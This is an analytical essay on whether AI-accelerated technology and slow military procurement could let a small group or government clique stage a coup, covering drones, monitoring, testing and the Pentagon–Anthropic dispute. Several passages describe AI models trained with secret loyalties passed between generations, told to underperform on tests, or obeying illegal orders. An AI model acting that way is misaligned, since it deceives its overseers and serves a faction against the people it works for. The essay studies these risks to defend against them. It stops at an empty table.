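The findings also give a rough idea of how much of a gain in working speed is lost before it reaches results. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Yet overall progress only doubled. The comparison is loose, because people tend to overrate their own productivity and the twelvefold figure is for the newest model alone. But AI research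 happens almost entirely on computers, so engineers who have to build and test a missile would presumably lose more of the benefit.

On the other hand, the acceleration may be increasing. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, and the twelvefold figure is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. If each point raises productivity by 15 percent, productivity doubles in about five points. So if the newer model is less than five points better than Mythos 5, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues would now come out above their threshold. Informal polls are weak evidence for that conclusion, but the September result may already be out of date.

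Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly extrapolates to AI that improves itself without people, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. One doubling at one company is weak evidence for any trend. CNA also reports METR's caution that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. A thirtyfold speed-up in technology is still a forecast, but evidence from 2026 makes the first step towards it look more likely than it did a year ago.

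Anthropic hasn't released its fastest models, whose training runs finished between July and October. The military can't begin to buy a technology it doesn't know exists, so its lag in the formula should start on the day the company has the technology, which may be months before launch. Six months of secrecy adds a year to the gap when *s* is 2, and 15 years when *s* is 30.

### How fast could factories multiply?

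*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, which matches Davidson and Hadshar's figure. Both estimates assume that robots already exist in large numbers and work well.

Robot production doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types, according to *how fast could robot production scale up* by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects that output can't grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are easy enough to get, with the main exception of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and exactly. Their supply currently limits the world to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current production. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond.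 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that people will also have to help build the first capable robots.

The formula leaves out the number of weapons each side has, which depends partly on production. A rival with a hundredth of the military's industrial capacity would need nearly seven years to catch up, even if its capacity doubled every year and the military's didn't grow. A faction that depends on having many weapons therefore needs either a long head start or control of existing factories.

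### Where years of progress mislead

The formula gives absurd answers if applied carelessly. Multiplying GAO's 12-year average by 30 gives a lag of 360 years. The military would fall that far behind only if technology advanced at 30 times its normal rate for all 12 years while the Pentagon kept building what it had ordered at the start.

AI would also shorten the military's lag. If AI did nine tenths of a three-year procurement process 30 times faster, the whole process would take less than five months, and the gap against a rival with no lag would fall from 90 years to about 12. Nine of those 12 years would come from the remaining tenth of the work, so the steps that AI can't speed up deserve the most attention.

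Some technologies would speed up more than others, and militaries adopt some faster than others, so the effects partly cancel out. Software is likely to accelerate most, but armed forces can also adopt it fastest. If software improved thirty times as fast as it does now and a military took three months longer than its rival to adopt it, the military would be seven and a half years behind, measured at today's pace of progress. Large platforms take far longer to buy, but they would probably accelerate less because they depend on slow physical work. If they improved three times as fast as they do now and the military were five years slower, it would be 15 years behind. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest a gap of 90 years in everything at once is unlikely.

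Finally, equal periods of technological progress can add very different amounts of fighting power. A century of ordinary progress includes antibiotics, contraceptives and solar panels, which do little to win a battle. The period between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb mattered enormously, though it lasted less than seven years. Some longer periods have mattered less than one would expect. The US Air Force first received the B-52 in the 1950s and is now paying for new engines to keep it flying.

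## Could a small group with newer technology defeat a large military?

Armies with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of their enemies' have sometimes defeated them decisively, but usually with similar numbers of troops and much more money. Davidson's hypothetical attacker would have a hundredth of its opponent's money. No modern war has tested whether such a force could win, and it looks doubtful in open battle. A coup is more plausible, because a group that wants to seize a government may not have to defeat the army.

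### Why a few decades might be enough

Over the past century or so, a 20-year lead in military technology has arguably been enough for a country as small as Israel to beat one as large as the United States. A commenter made this claim under Davidson's 2025 post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, and suggested 40 years for anyone who finds 20 too few. The commenter is almost certainly Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, because he calls that scenario his own best guess.

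Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, rates countries like chess players, so that a country 400 points ahead would win about nine times in ten. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had such a lead over the entire world of 1910. He notes that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and thinks only a shortage of ammunition could stop fighter planes facing planes 30 years older. He thinks a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world, but none did because the leading powers stayed close together.

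If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster than it did in the industrial revolution, the same lead takes between about four months and three years to build. Kokotajlo puts the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30 percent or more. He is mainly worried about an AI taking over, and he admits he is not a historian.

Both arguments seem to come from the same person, so they count as one opinion. Most of his examples compare whole countries, and Germany in 1939 had the factories and soldiers of a great power. Colonial conquest, which he also mentions, is closer to Davidson's hundredth, because small European forces beat large empires. But the Europeans often had large local armies fighting beside them, and in the Americas epidemics killed many of their opponents.

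### The Gulf War

The usual modern example is the Gulf War of 1991. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay about superintelligence and national power, uses it to illustrate how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had stealth aircraft, precision weapons and far better sensors. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article about American weapons programmes, recounts that the coalition's ground forces drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait in 100 hours. Political scientist Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) puts the coalition's losses at about 240 dead out of 795,000 troops. Estimates of Iraqi deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands.

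The coalition had newer weapons than Iraq, but it also had far more money and a force of comparable size. The war is therefore good evidence that quality can decide a contest between forces of similar size, but we can't infer from it how much quality would make up for having a hundredth of the enemy's budget.

A simple model gives some idea. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that when every weapon can fire at every enemy, numbers matter more than quality:

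fighting strength = quality of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

Under this formula, a force with a hundredth as many weapons needs each one to be 10,000 times as effective to break even. If the battle is a series of separate duels, the number of weapons isn't squared, so 100 times is enough. If the newer weapons cost a tenth as much as the old ones, $10 billion buys a tenth as many as the military has, and each needs to be only 100 times as effective under the first rule or 10 times under the second. Real battles fit neither rule well, but the model suggests that the attacker would need weapons that were both much better and much cheaper.

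### How forces fight

Biddle argues that the coalition needed both new technology and skill to win as it did. Iraqi units parked armoured vehicles behind piles of loose sand, which didn't stop American shells and showed the gunners where to aim. They also posted too few lookouts. Biddle concludes that new technology let skilled troops punish such mistakes far more severely than before. But better weapons alone don't explain the victory, since American marines in older tanks also broke through with very light losses. In a later book, *Military Power* (2004), he argues more generally that how armies use their forces matters at least as much as what they own. Troops who spread out, use cover and combine different kinds of weapons can survive against much newer equipment.

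It isn't obvious which side this would favour in a coup. A few executives or officials would have no experienced troops, but AI that can design weapons might also be good at tactics. A surprise attack in peacetime would also catch soldiers in their barracks, in a worse position than the Iraqis were. Units that survived the first day could disperse and hide, which would shrink the attacker's advantage.

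The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is a more recent example of technology failing to bring victory. Steckler cites an official who said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's AI model Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so finding targets was probably no longer what limited the campaign. Steckler judges that the faster strikes haven't led to strategic success, and compares them to the bombing of Vietnam, where the number of sorties was also a poor measure of progress.

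A coup may require only seizing the capital and controlling the chain of command, which is a smaller objective than forcing a hostile country to give in. But the new rulers then have to govern, and beating an army within weeks doesn't end resistance, as the United States learned in Iraq after 2003.

### New weapons often disappoint

Officials have often expected too much of new weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. The barrels wore out quickly and the ships couldn't supply enough power, so the Navy cancelled the gun in 2021. An Air Force secretary thought a laser on a Boeing 747 might be as significant as the atomic bomb. The Pentagon shelved the laser in 2011 because the planes would have had to circle inside enemy airspace.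 Russia has fired hypersonic missiles at Ukraine, but Ukraine has shot many of them down, and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

Technology that works can still be a bad investment. Germany's V-2 missile and jet fighter were far more advanced than most weapons of the Second World War, but they took resources from proven weapons and arrived too late to make up for the loss.

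More broadly, the article argues that people overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. At the start of the Gulf War, portable GPS receivers weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use. Now almost every American vehicle and missile depends on GPS. In Davidson's scenario, long-run improvements would take only a few years, so past disappointments are only a partial guide. But GPS improved because soldiers used it and engineers fixed what went wrong. A secret group couldn't test its technology in combat before its coup, so it would have to learn from simulations and a few hidden trials.

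Opponents also adapt. In the early 1970s the United States began to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. Officials assumed the Soviet Union couldn't match this for a generation, but it soon did. This is a strong objection to the idea that a country could stay dominant through one invention. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a small group could use one to stage a coup, because a coup has to succeed only once, before anyone has had time to respond.

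### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons limit what a lead in other weapons can achieve. A group that wanted to dominate other nuclear powers would have to destroy or intercept almost all of their warheads. Officials have been overconfident about this too. In 1966, the US Secretary of the Army said engineers had solved all the major problems of missile defence. The United States opened a single site in 1975 and closed it within months, because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack.

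Nuclear weapons protect a government much less against domestic attackers than foreign ones. A president would probably not order a nuclear strike on Washington to stop a coup, and a group that captured the chain of command might gain control of the arsenal. US nuclear weapons are therefore a serious obstacle to Davidson's attacker only if the attacker is outside the US or wants to rule more than one country.

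### What $10 billion would buy

A small group with $10 billion could buy ten million small attack drones at Ukrainian prices of about $1,000 each. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler, so the group could match that rate for three years. If the drones cost $100,000 each, like the Switchblades that the Pentagon bought for Replicator, the money would last 11 days at that rate. Besides its drones, Ukraine has a large army and fires millions of artillery shells a year, yet it has resisted Russia without defeating it.

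An American group might pay closer to the higher price. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons. Conspirators could ignore the rules, but they would have to order motors and batteries by the million from China. They would also need drones that fly themselves, because a group that hired and trained thousands of pilots wouldn't stay secret for long. Every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot.

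Decades of further progress might solve the problem of autonomy. A Ukrainian company already sells an AI guidance module for $300, and AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This roughly fivefold gain is still far short of the hundredfold or greater advantage that Lanchester's rules require when the weapons cost the same.

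The cost would be lower if the group attacked only leaders and command posts. Ten thousand drones would cost $10 million at Ukrainian prices and $1 billion at Switchblade prices, so money wouldn't be the obstacle. The group would depend on surprise and on the rest of the military staying out of the fight. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

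Some routes need hardly any production at all. The judgements below are rough.

| Route | Factories | What the group would need most |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on command networks | None | Hacking skills far beyond those of the military's defenders |
| Hijacking the military's own robots and AI | None | A military that already relies on autonomous weapons |
| Sabotage of command systems by people or small drones | None or one | Surprise, and soldiers who don't intervene |
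| A drone army that can fight regular units | Many | Millions of parts and reliable autonomy |
| Advanced aircraft, missiles and missile defences | Many | Long trials that are hard to hide |

A cyber attack could stop commanders from giving orders, but the attacker would still need people or machines to occupy a building or arrest a president. Hijacking autonomous weapons would provide the machines, although Forethought thinks today's militaries use too few of these weapons for hacking alone to make a coup possible.

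Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: exploiting a flawed command structure, planting secret loyalties, hacking the systems, or secretly building a private force. Only the private force would work against a military that had not yet adopted such AI. Slow procurement therefore increases the danger from a private force but reduces the danger from the other three methods, which complicates Davidson's case against it.

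### Exclusive access to the most capable AI

A small group could gain a large lead over everyone else if it controlled the most capable AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the term "exclusive access" for a situation where a few people can use AI that is much better than anyone else's at weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking. They expect access to the most capable AI to narrow in two ways.

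Fewer organisations will be able to compete in AI development. Training the largest models keeps getting more expensive, and the report cites an estimate that a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company may also extend its lead over its rivals. A government might then merge the remaining projects into one for security reasons.

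Access could also narrow inside the leading organisation. Companies would probably keep an AI with superhuman skill at designing weapons away from the public and most of their staff. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted, unmonitored use, perhaps arguing that it made him more productive. A head of state could do the same, citing national security. Today many researchers need access to the best models to do their jobs, but if AI took over the research, the company could replace them and leave only a few leaders in control.

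Those leaders might be able to hide how capable their AI systems were. They could tell a system that was secretly loyal to them to do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimated it. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how long such a lead would last. Kokotajlo imagines a project that keeps its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, so it can move ahead of each rival without inventing more than all of them together. He also expects spying and leaks to continue at roughly their present pace while research speeds up. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb.

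In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson replies that companies sell what they invent, and every product gives competitors something to copy. If the competitors also have good AI, copying could speed up as much as inventing. Kokotajlo answers that a rival six months behind would have far weaker AI, and anything it copied would already be obsolete. Davidson agrees this is plausible if AI improves itself very quickly.

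A few months' lead over the army may be enough for a coup. Other AI companies have no troops, so they couldn't stop an attack by force even if their models were nearly as good. But they could help the military protect its networks, which is one reason to prefer several AI companies of similar strength to a single dominant one. Forethought likewise considers the risk significantly higher if there is only one leading project.

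### A company and a government clique

Davidson's post treats a private company and a clique inside the government as examples of the same danger, but they would have different advantages.

An AI company would have the newest models, the engineers and the data centres, but no army bases or explosives stockpile, and police could act as soon as they found an arsenal. Its easiest routes to defeating a large military would therefore be cyber attack and secret loyalties in systems it sold to the military.

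A government clique could operate behind official secrecy, and it might already control soldiers, test ranges and weapons. It would also need a smaller technological lead, because it could use part of the existing military against the rest. It might lack the most capable AI, unless the government had taken over the leading project or a company agreed to help. Officials might also refuse its orders or warn Congress.

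Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which a company persuades the government to pool rival companies' compute in one national project, supposedly to beat China, and the company's own leaders end up in charge of it. This would not require a secret factory, and most of it could happen in public.

### Could anyone prepare a coup unseen?

Today, the people who work on a secret weapons programme are the most likely to expose it. The programme would need engineers, machinists, guards and accountants, any of whom might talk. AI could remove most of these jobs. In the discussion with Davidson, Kokotajlo predicts that the number of people who know the important secrets could fall to zero. Whistleblowers would therefore be most useful before then. They might notice an executive who wanted to use a model without any record of it, or who was replacing a whole department with AI that followed only his orders.

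Factories are harder to automate in secret. A group that wanted a drone army would have to buy motors, batteries and explosives in large quantities and test its drones outdoors. Steckler reports that some electronic parts for motors come from only two or three suppliers in the world. Investigators could watch those suppliers for unusual orders, but would miss some buyers. Russia, for example, still gets Nvidia's Jetson processors for its drones through the grey market, although Western governments are trying hard to stop it.

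An industrial explosion would make this kind of detection harder. If thousands of new factories were turning out robots, one more order for a million motors would attract little attention, and a plant could switch from delivery drones to attack drones with little visible change from the outside. Explosives and live-fire trials would still stand out.

Unusual use of compute is another possible sign. Large data centres are easy to find because they need so much electricity and cooling, but inspectors couldn't tell from a data centre's location or power use whether its chips were answering customers' questions or designing malicious software. They would need the company's internal records of which models ran, for how long and on whose orders. Forethought recommends that companies share information about how they use compute, and that their security should work even against senior executives.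 That would probably mean giving somebody outside the company a copy of the records, so that the executives couldn't secretly change them.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are evidence that a company can open its internal data to outsiders. But Anthropic invited METR, and a company with something to hide presumably wouldn't invite outsiders in.

A group that relied on software alone would leave very little evidence. It could develop its weapons in an ordinary data centre and test them on copies of the target's software. Even complete records of this work might not show that the group planned an attack, because companies search for security flaws in much the same way in order to fix them. The military might have no unmistakable sign of the threat until its networks failed.

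### The danger of the watchers

Monitoring that could catch a conspiracy would also be useful to conspirators. An agency that could inspect every AI company, trace the sale of every motor and read employees' messages would know who had dangerous capabilities and who was likely to resist a coup. A government clique would want to control that agency, or at least exempt its own projects. Forethought warns that a head of state with loyal AI could use it for surveillance and to target political opponents. A monitoring agency that answered only to that head of state would make a coup easier.

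Some kinds of monitoring carry less of this risk. Checks on explosives, drone parts and large data centres require much less personal information than reading private messages. Legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing gives the state no new power over anyone. A government can also divide the information among bodies that answer to different people. Forethought wants technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive, and a legislature that could inspect secret military projects would be better able to check a clique in the executive. But each additional inspector could leak commercial or military secrets, so companies and generals would have reasons to object.

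### Could monitoring make a delay unnecessary?

Monitoring might be enough to stop a company that needed factories. Police with a warrant could close a half-finished drone plant, however advanced the designs were, because the company wouldn't yet have the drones to resist them. If inspectors found the plant early and the authorities acted at once, a military three years behind the newest technology would be in little more danger than one that had kept up.

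Monitoring is a poor defence against cyberweapons because a group may be able to develop one without leaving clear signs. The military therefore has to be able to survive an attack, which requires giving its network defenders AI about as good as the attacker's before the attacker can use its lead. Armed forces can install new software on existing equipment within weeks when they trust it, so this is more realistic than modernising the whole military. But it is still a form of faster procurement, and it only works if the leading company shares its best models with the defenders.

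Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for slowing the industrial explosion than for slowing the intelligence explosion. It would also do little about a government clique unless someone outside the clique's control, such as Congress or the courts, could see the results and act on them.

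## What would make fast procurement safe enough to end a delay?

Davidson doesn't say how to tell when procurement is fast and safe enough to end a delay. A government that held back a whole technology would need a clearer standard. Without one, generals might declare success early to get new weapons, and people who dislike AI might always find a reason to wait longer.

A usable test would have to cover at least four things. The delay could end when the military was able to buy equipment that

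- works in combat, against an enemy who jams, deceives and shoots at it;
- resists tampering by its supplier, by foreign spies and by insiders;
- obeys lawful orders from people entitled to give them, and no others;
- reaches trained troops within a permitted lag.

The permitted lag depends on how fast technology is advancing. Let *G* be the largest gap the military can tolerate, in years of ordinary progress. As before, *s* is the speed-up, *L* the military's lag and *l* the rival's. The military is quick enough if

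*L* ≤ *l* + *G* ÷ *s*

If the gap is five years, as in the earlier example, and a rival needs three months, the military has nine months at a tenfold speed-up and five at a thirtyfold one. The main difficulty is that all the checking for the first three requirements has to fit into the same few months as production and training. These numbers are illustrative, and neither they nor the four requirements come from Davidson.

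The test should also examine the buying process, because one good drone is little evidence that the next one will be good. A government could plant faults and backdoors (secret ways into a system) in some of the products on offer and see whether its testers find them before the deadline. Forethought recommends something similar for AI models, with several independent groups trying to make a model break its rules.

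### Does the equipment work?

Rushing development can add more time than it saves. THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles, had its first contract in 1992 and its first tests in 1995. Steckler recounts that after years of failures the manufacturer, Lockheed, blamed rushed development and quality control. The Army didn't field the first system until 2008. Haste seems to have added to the delay, though THAAD would probably have been late anyway because hitting one missile with another is hard.

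Long testing doesn't guarantee safety either. The Navy cleared its Fire Scout helicopter in 2019, seven years after signing the contract, yet accidents grounded the fleet for months the following year. Replicator fielded the Switchblade attack drone quickly by Pentagon standards, but the drone did badly in Ukraine because its limited early trials hadn't prepared it for the heavy jamming there. A shorter trial against people who were really trying to jam it might have been more useful than a long one without them.

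Automation also creates a risk that people will trust a machine too much. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe how American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely by themselves, and their operators had learned to accept their output. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the operators had no way to question the sensors when the system's assumptions stopped holding. The shootdowns happened even though the Patriot did one narrow job and had been tested for decades.

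Companies replace their language models every few months, so a test result for one version may not hold for the next. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon for relying on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. The latest public figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main system for spotting targets, are from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Commanders have since used it to help choose targets in Iran. Maven may be far better now, but outsiders can't tell. Kane and Chaudhry propose comparing every new version with human analysts on classified data and having testers try to trick it.

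The Pentagon now has fewer people to do such work. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74 percent and the budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler. Kane and Chaudhry put the staff cut at roughly half and say the office had seven days to make it. The office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. Two former directors of testing have warned that troops could receive "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most."

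On either figure, the office cannot run the test that would end a delay. Someone would first have to rebuild or replace the office. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent centres at universities and federally funded laboratories, some of which already evaluate classified systems. Independent centres would suit a delay well, since the military has an obvious interest in passing tests it runs on itself.

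### Whose orders would the machines obey?

A general who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on other people, and that machines could end this dependence in two ways.

Forethought imagines a crisis in which the military hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The president argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first. When the president later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. A vague specification and a tight deadline are enough for this to happen, even if nobody is planning a coup when the robots are bought.

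A secret loyalty is harder to notice. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to give the next generation of models a hidden disposition to serve him, and those models pass it on to the generation they design. Eventually the company sells the military a control system for its robots that behaves perfectly in every trial but obeys him instead of the military when it matters. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Forethought expects careful testing before any military deployment, but thinks the testers could easily miss a secret loyalty if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs.

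Forethought proposes that AI developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how a model should behave. Auditors would check the model, its training data and its training code for secret loyalties. The developer's security would have to protect against its own executives, who are the most likely culprits. Governments would buy only from developers that met these conditions. They would also buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person directed enough of it to stage a coup.

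If an audit misses a loyalty hidden in one company's model, splitting the purchases among several companies limits the damage to part of the force. Splitting them also takes more time. Steckler notes that each additional type of drone adds to the burden of storing, moving and repairing equipment, and units have to learn to use each one. The third requirement of the test is therefore in tension with the fourth, and a government in a hurry would be tempted to settle for one supplier.

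Buying weapons faster could cause the coup it was supposed to prevent. Suppose a government is so afraid of a private drone army that it rushes to buy autonomous weapons of its own, and chooses the company with the best AI because any other supplier would take longer. Copies of one model would then control a large part of the armed forces. If that model were secretly loyal to one person, he wouldn't need $10 billion, a hidden factory or a supply of explosives to build an army, because the government would already have bought and guarded one. A president who had insisted on personal obedience would control the same army openly.

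The danger depends on what the military buys. A robot with a rifle can arrest people, which a program that drafts contracts can't do, so it would make sense to automate paperwork and network defence first, and weapons that fire without a human decision last. Even network defence needs an audit, though, because software that protects the command system could also shut it down.

American policy deals with part of this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders that no company or adversary should be able to disable the AI that troops depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from interfering after delivery, but not from training a loyalty into the model beforehand, since nothing would need altering later. The memorandum also requires AI systems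 to follow the law and respect the chain of command, but its public text has no rule for a machine whose legitimate commander orders something illegal, which is the gap in Forethought's example of the robots.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler considers that phrase deliberately loose, so meeting it would hardly be enough to end a delay. Ending one would require a stated answer to what a weapon does when its orders conflict with the law, and trials in which a real officer gives it an unlawful order.

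### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon has meanwhile set a speed target that would satisfy Davidson. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, is a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wants the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

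For language models, 30 days is well within the five months that the formula allows at a thirtyfold speed-up. But Hegseth's 30 days start only at public release, which can be months after the company has the model. Adoption also takes longer than installation, because units then have to learn what the model is good for.

"We must accept", Hegseth wrote in his memo, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its makers intended, but the memo doesn't define the word, and in Pentagon prose it could also mean agreement between offices. If Hegseth meant it in the first sense, he ranked a slow military as a worse danger than a disloyal or unpredictable one, and that ranking is incompatible with the test for ending a delay.

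The rest of the memo is consistent with either reading. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting and hiring. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Officials are to judge projects by how fast they deploy and how much people use them. The strategy also launched seven projects to set the pace, including one on battle simulation and another that aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years."

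Those projects were due to hold their first demonstrations in July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had said nothing about their progress. Congress had also authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI, but all three deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them. The process for removing checks was therefore running well before the means of creating new ones were in place.

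Supporters of fast adoption have serious reasons. Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, so a force using models months or years old will lose to one using newer models. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, add that inventing good AI achieves little if the military never gets beyond trials. Both held senior posts at the Pentagon, where Plumb ran the AI office. They describe a command-and-control programme that had its first usable version in 18 months and was in use worldwide six months later, because soldiers, engineers and senior officials developed it together. They call the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy", since the Pentagon already had human oversight and lines of accountability to prevent disasters.

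That argument dates from August 2025, before the Barrier Removal Board existed. It supports fast procurement with those safeguards in place, but gives much weaker support to a policy that lets a board waive some of them.

Critics disagree about how much speed is good. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object to the whole strategy because it measures success by the rate of adoption when it should measure reliability. They also think American planners have wrongly equated better technology with security since the Second World War. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, worry about the suppliers. Many of the systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon may not have the data to check their performance, and the companies that sell them have a growing say in the rules for testing and buying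 them. Kane and Chaudhry are closer to the supporters. They think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but that the Pentagon now lacks the engineers, computers, data and test methods to use its new freedom well.

Toh and Ayoub's complaint may matter most for ending a delay. No matter how many trials it runs, a buyer that can't look inside a system can't rule out a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

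Goussac and Boulanin's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers reforms in Ukraine, the United States and Britain. It finds that states' legal duties and public promises on military AI require procurement offices to ask whether they need a system at all, keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims, and be clear about who is responsible for each decision. It is difficult to establish whether states do this in their new, faster processes.

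Goussac and Boulanin accept that speed and safeguards can conflict, but they don't think a state has to choose between them. They would include safeguards from the start, as requirements that officials can test and write into a contract, because adding them to a finished product costs more. They also want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, down to acceptable error rates and test methods, and to discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. Published standards would also help with a delay, because outsiders could see how close the military was to meeting them. But a standard for loyalty is far harder to write than one for error rates, and nobody yet has a reliable test for loyalty.

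### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about who may limit what a military AI does. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but in later negotiations it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough for such weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon replied that once it has bought a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

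On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that the government had historically kept this label for foreign adversaries. But removing Claude took time. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March that the military was still using Claude in its bombing of Iran.

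Two courts have since ruled differently, under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the label in March and struck it down on 27 August as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models already installed in national security systems, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

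On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that its motives were irrelevant.

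Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

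Both courts have a point about the technology. A company can control what its model will do without a backdoor, by training in limits before delivery. Anthropic does this openly to keep Claude from doing certain things, but an executive could use the same method to train in a secret loyalty. The Pentagon's general fear of suppliers is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every company that sells the military a model the military can't inspect, so excluding Anthropic doesn't solve the problem.

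The dispute also complicates Forethought's proposal that suppliers build limits into government contracts and enforce them technically, so that a leader planning a coup can't remove them alone. A coup is not a lawful use, so a ban on helping with one is compatible in principle with Hegseth's clause. But someone has to decide what is lawful when the government itself is breaking the law. If the model or the company that trained it decides, a private firm has a veto over the armed forces. If the executive branch decides, the limit fails in the one situation it exists for. Congress could avoid both problems by writing a few prohibitions into law and having someone outside the executive branch check that suppliers have trained their models to follow them.

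One possibly useful result of the quarrel is that in May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight. That looks like Forethought's advice to use several suppliers, but it protects against a coup only if the Pentagon divides its critical systems among them. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the capacity to evaluate the companies' models hasn't grown to match. They also fear that the Pentagon now has a reason to prefer the suppliers with the fewest limits.

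### Could AI do the buying?

In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, Davidson proposes automating procurement but doesn't go through the process to see which parts AI could do. The table is a rough attempt at this and assumes AI considerably better than today's.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
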